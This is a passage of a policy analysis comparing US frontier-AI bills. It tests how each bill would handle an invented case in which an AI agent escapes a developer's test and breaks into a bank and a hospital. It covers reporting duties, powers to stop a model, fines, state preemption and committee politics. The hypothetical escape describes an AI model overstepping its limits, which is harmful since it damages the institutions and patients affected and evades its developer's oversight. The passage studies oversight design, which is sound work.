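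A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. The bill defines a frontier model by how well it performs dangerous tasks, or could perform them after modification, and does not mention computation. It would therefore cover models that meet this definition with little computation, but a developer could not tell from its computing records whether the law applied.

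Under this design, agencies could do almost nothing about the hypothetical incident. The duty to give the NSA access begins before a release, and the developer does not plan to release this model. The Attorney General can seek fines from a developer that releases a model without giving the NSA access, but not from one whose test goes wrong. No agency gets a new power to stop the related version, and the board cannot investigate. The FBI could still investigate the break-ins as possible crimes.

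Incident reporting under the bill is voluntary. The developer, the bank, the hospital or an outside researcher could report to a database that the standards institute would run with the cybersecurity agency. The bill defines an incident to include any event that materially increases the danger to life, health, property or the environment, so the February alert would qualify. The institute would also link reports about the same incident under a single number. If the bank and the hospital each sent in a vague report, its staff might notice that both described the same incident. Nothing in the FRONTIER Act is designed to connect reports in this way.

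The hospital thinks it has a computer fault and the bank doesn't know that anything happened, so neither has a reason to report to the database. The developer knows what happened but may prefer to keep it private. The database would leave out names unless those named consented, but customers who had noticed the hospital's outage might still guess which hospital it was. The database would work much better if developers had to contribute and everyone else could choose whether to.

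The enforcement clause also needs redrafting. A developer would be fined at least $100,000 for each day that its model is on sale without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". It would first have seven days to avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and providing access. It is unclear whether a developer that gave access on time would owe the fine if the NSA's guidance was late. The minimum fine is also small, at less than three minutes' revenue for the developer in the example, although a court could impose more.

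### A new independent agency

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. The agent in the example meets at least that criterion, since it has just done this at a bank and a hospital.

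A pause would come before an agency, so testing the agency on an incident requires assumptions about its eventual powers. This test assumes that the agency receives reports within 72 hours, employs its own investigators, can demand records, and can stop a model without showing a risk of mass death. It also assumes that the agency must forward reports to any regulator whose industry is affected.

The agency would then hear from the developer by Tuesday 9 March. It could alert the bank and health regulators that afternoon, obtain the logs and decide whether the related version was safe to use. The bank supervisor would check whether customers needed new account details, and the health department would ask whether the lockout had put patients at risk. This design produces the best response of the four, but it is the only one whose powers were chosen to fit the case. The FRONTIER Act would do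 nearly as well if the same powers were added.

Unlike the other designs, the Sanders-Casar approach would pause advanced AI work until the agency exists. This would give developers a strong reason to want the agency soon, but less reason to want a good one. A weak agency with ten staff might satisfy the law and end the pause, unless Congress set minimum powers and staffing. Until Congress agreed, the pause would also stop useful work at developers whose tests were safe.

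The table sets out the results. Day 0 is the day of the break-ins.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November | Warner's bill | Independent agency, with assumed powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told, and when? | Under secretary by day 8; police by day 6 if lives are at risk. Open: what counts as loss of control | Possibly the government in February, after the alert. Open: definition of a near miss | Nobody, unless someone volunteers | Agency by day 8 |
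| Who investigates? | A licensed verifier, if the under secretary asks. Open: deadline, and whether it must be a new one | Open: any further powers to investigate | FBI, under existing criminal law | The agency's own staff |
| Who may stop the model? | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk only | Government may also issue corrective orders. Open: how serious the danger must be | Nobody, before a release | The agency. Open: what courts may review |
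| Who may fine? | Courts, at the request of federal or state attorneys general, for late reports or a broken framework | Open: final penalties | Courts, at the Attorney General's request, but not for this incident | Open: the agency itself or a court |
| What do bank and health regulators do? | Supervise the bank and hospital. Open: whether they receive the report | Same. Open: whether they receive the report | Same, with whatever the database contains | Same, with the report and the agency's findings |

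None of these designs directly shortens the five days in which the developer noticed nothing. Cutting the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24 would save two days, while good monitoring could save nearly five. The July bill could improve monitoring indirectly, because the under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and verifiers would check how developers watch for risks.

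### Objections to the designs

**An office without money or staff.** *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July bill creates the under secretary in a definition and has no section establishing an office. The bill never mentions CAISI, which already evaluates models for the department on a small budget. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors included $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

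Supporters could reply that such a clause only authorises spending, and that Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The department could also move staff from CAISI, and private verifiers would do much of the technical work. The objection is still strong, because officials must judge whether a verifier's methods are sound, and the under secretary would have only 180 days to write three sets of rules. She could charge fees only to cover registering developers. Permission to hire at higher salaries also matters, because an ordinary budget increase does not provide it.

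Verification would start late even with enough staff. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first verifier got its licence three months later, the largest developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the beginning, but would have no verifiers' reports to base them on for about two years.

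**Employees who report incidents.** Under the bill, any member of the public could confidentially report an incident to the under secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that an employee who does so has no protection from being fired for it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, slightly overstates the problem when it criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

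The June draft would have given such employees their jobs back with double back pay. In the invented case, an engineer who understood the February alert could have warned the government before anyone broke into a hospital. Congress could protect her in a separate law, but the protection should take effect no later than the reporting channel.

The Department of Commerce exists largely to help American business, and its Secretary would decide whether to shut down one of the country's most valuable companies. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest before Congress split it. Under the July bill, the Secretary appoints the under secretary and must consult her about an emergency order, but he doesn't need her agreement. She can't issue an order if he refuses.

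The department does have relevant experience, since it already houses CAISI and runs export controls. The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days. But it doesn't require him to tell anyone when he decides not to act, and inaction is the failure that a conflict of interest would be expected to produce. Senate confirmation, as in Trahan's outline, would give the under secretary a little more standing, but letting her issue a short provisional order on her own authority would help more.

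Recent events have not helped the department's reputation for independence. Lau and colleagues report that in November members of both parties criticized how the administration had policed sales of AI chips to China. Policing chip sales is a different job from stopping a dangerous model, but both require the department to restrain companies it wants to succeed.

**Loss of state oversight.** The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" leaves some room for argument about California's law, which was already in force when the sponsors wrote the bill. States could still enforce general laws, protect children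 and regulate how companies use AI.

The bill does not clearly prevent a state from giving its own officials the power to stop a model. The preemption clause covers only disclosure, audits and reporting, and the clause on emergency orders binds only the federal government. The sponsors may not have intended this, and developers would contest such a law.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The June draft went further and would have frozen all state laws aimed at AI development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that freeze.

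Under the July bill, state attorneys general could receive reports and sue, so states would keep some influence. But California's emergency office, which now gets reports directly, would depend on the attorney general to pass them on. *Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that a court might strike down parts of the federal law after it had displaced the state laws. Congress could address this by providing that a state's law takes effect again if a court strikes down the federal duty that replaced it.

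Trahan's newer approach, a federal minimum that states may exceed, avoids most of these losses but requires someone to decide which law is stronger. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, while the July bill's is $1 million a day, so the federal fine becomes larger after three days. New York also defines an incident more narrowly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would make this comparison. The simplest approach would be to compare the laws one duty at a time and let developers send the same report to every recipient.

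A single agency would be a single point of failure, because it might miss an incident that several would have caught, or come under the influence of the companies it regulates. This objection is weaker for detecting incidents than for stopping models, since the sector regulators would still exist. The July bill creates nearly the same problem without a new agency, because only the Secretary may act against an imminent catastrophe. A verifier who finds one must refer it to him within 72 hours, but he has no deadline for responding and need not explain a refusal. Requiring him to answer in writing within two days, with a copy to Congress, would make it much harder for him to ignore a warning.

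### What the White House and the developers want

The White House wants light, uniform federal rules, and in March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its June executive order, which is voluntary for developers, reflects the same preference, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* explains. Officials have also opposed state laws directly. In February they told Utah's senate leader that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill died in the state senate, although a fellow Republican had written it and a House committee had approved it without dissent.

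Uniform rules have advantages. Research on regulatory fragmentation finds that inconsistent requirements cost companies more than duplicate ones do, and uniform rules would spare engineers from comparing definitions during an incident. But a uniform rule doesn't have to be light. A single national rule could require a report within a day and unlimited access to logs. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a voluntary standard, every developer would face the same rule, but nobody would be entitled to hear about what happened at the hospital.

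The administration has tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already displaces some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can displace state law. The group is right that an executive order alone cannot displace state law. An existing federal law can displace a state law that conflicts with it, but Congress has passed hardly any rules on frontier AI incidents.

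OpenAI called for national rules in June in a document that Khan analysed provision by provision. It proposed that CAISI evaluate models before release, without the power to block them. This would do little in the invented case, because the agent escaped from a test of a model the developer did not plan to release. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, and Lau and colleagues report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the June executive order by proposing compulsory third-party testing. His proposal resembles the FRONTIER Act's use of licensed verifiers, and it would help here only if testing began before developers ran a model as an agent on their own systems.

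Both companies have a commercial interest in national rules, apart from their views on safety. One law is cheaper to follow than several, and a company with a large compliance department can bear duties that would burden a new competitor. Their support for a bill is therefore weak evidence that the bill is strict enough, though this isn't a reason to reject their proposals, many of which go beyond what the White House wants.

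Preemption is also the most valuable concession that supporters of regulation can offer in exchange for compulsory duties. Many companies and Trump officials want it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, although the conservative Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter". In the Congress that begins in January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would normally need four Republican senators to bring a bill to a final vote. They would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted. Trahan's revision drops much of the preemption that might attract those votes.

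### How committees influence the choice of agency

Each congressional committee oversees particular departments and usually handles the bills that concern them. A member who wants to influence AI policy therefore has a reason to give the work to an agency her own committee oversees, even if another agency would do it better. The 2026 proposals fit this pattern fairly well.

| Proposal | Agency in charge | Committee connection | Status in early December 2026 |
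|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | New under secretary in Commerce | Reports go to House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce, among others | Introduced in July; 11 co-sponsors by mid-November |
| Trahan's revision | Same office, with a Senate-confirmed head | Same committees, presumably | Outline of 19 November; no bill text reported by 26 November |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Standards institute, NSA and Attorney General | Warner may soon chair the Senate Intelligence Committee | Text names no committee and has no bill number |
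| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New agency | No existing committee is the obvious choice | Introduced in both houses in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | House Homeland Security | In committee since July |
| House Science Committee's AI centre bill | Standards officials in Commerce | House Science | Approved by the committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Reports of the gravest incidents go to several committees' chairs | Introduced; no later action reported |

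The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the invented incident would qualify.

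A dispute between committees can also divide authority within a single department. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation, which the Secretary would run through the under secretary responsible for standards. The FRONTIER Act would give incident reports and licences to a different under secretary. If both passed unchanged, the engineers who understood the model might work for one official while the California developer's report went to the other. The July bill does not require the two officials to share the report.

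This doesn't prove that sponsors chose agencies for selfish reasons, since members who work on intelligence know the NSA well and may sincerely trust it with model weights. Stronger evidence of self-protection comes from House Democrats' debate about a select panel, a special committee that would consider AI across all departments. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled it out in October. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

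A select panel would see a bank, a hospital and a developer as parts of one problem, which a banking committee would be less likely to do. But the panel might have little power to act, because the House often allows such panels to hold hearings but not to approve bills. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

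This rivalry most hurts proposals for an independent agency, because no committee chair would clearly oversee the new agency and several might lose part of one they already oversee. The easiest bill to pass may therefore be one that adds AI to an existing department's work, even if a separate agency would be better. A compromise could cost committee chairs very little by letting each committee keep its own agencies but requiring all of those agencies to receive the same incident reports through a single office.

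Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Lieu wants the House to act on his bill before then. The other sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs, and the new Speaker will decide which committees receive them.
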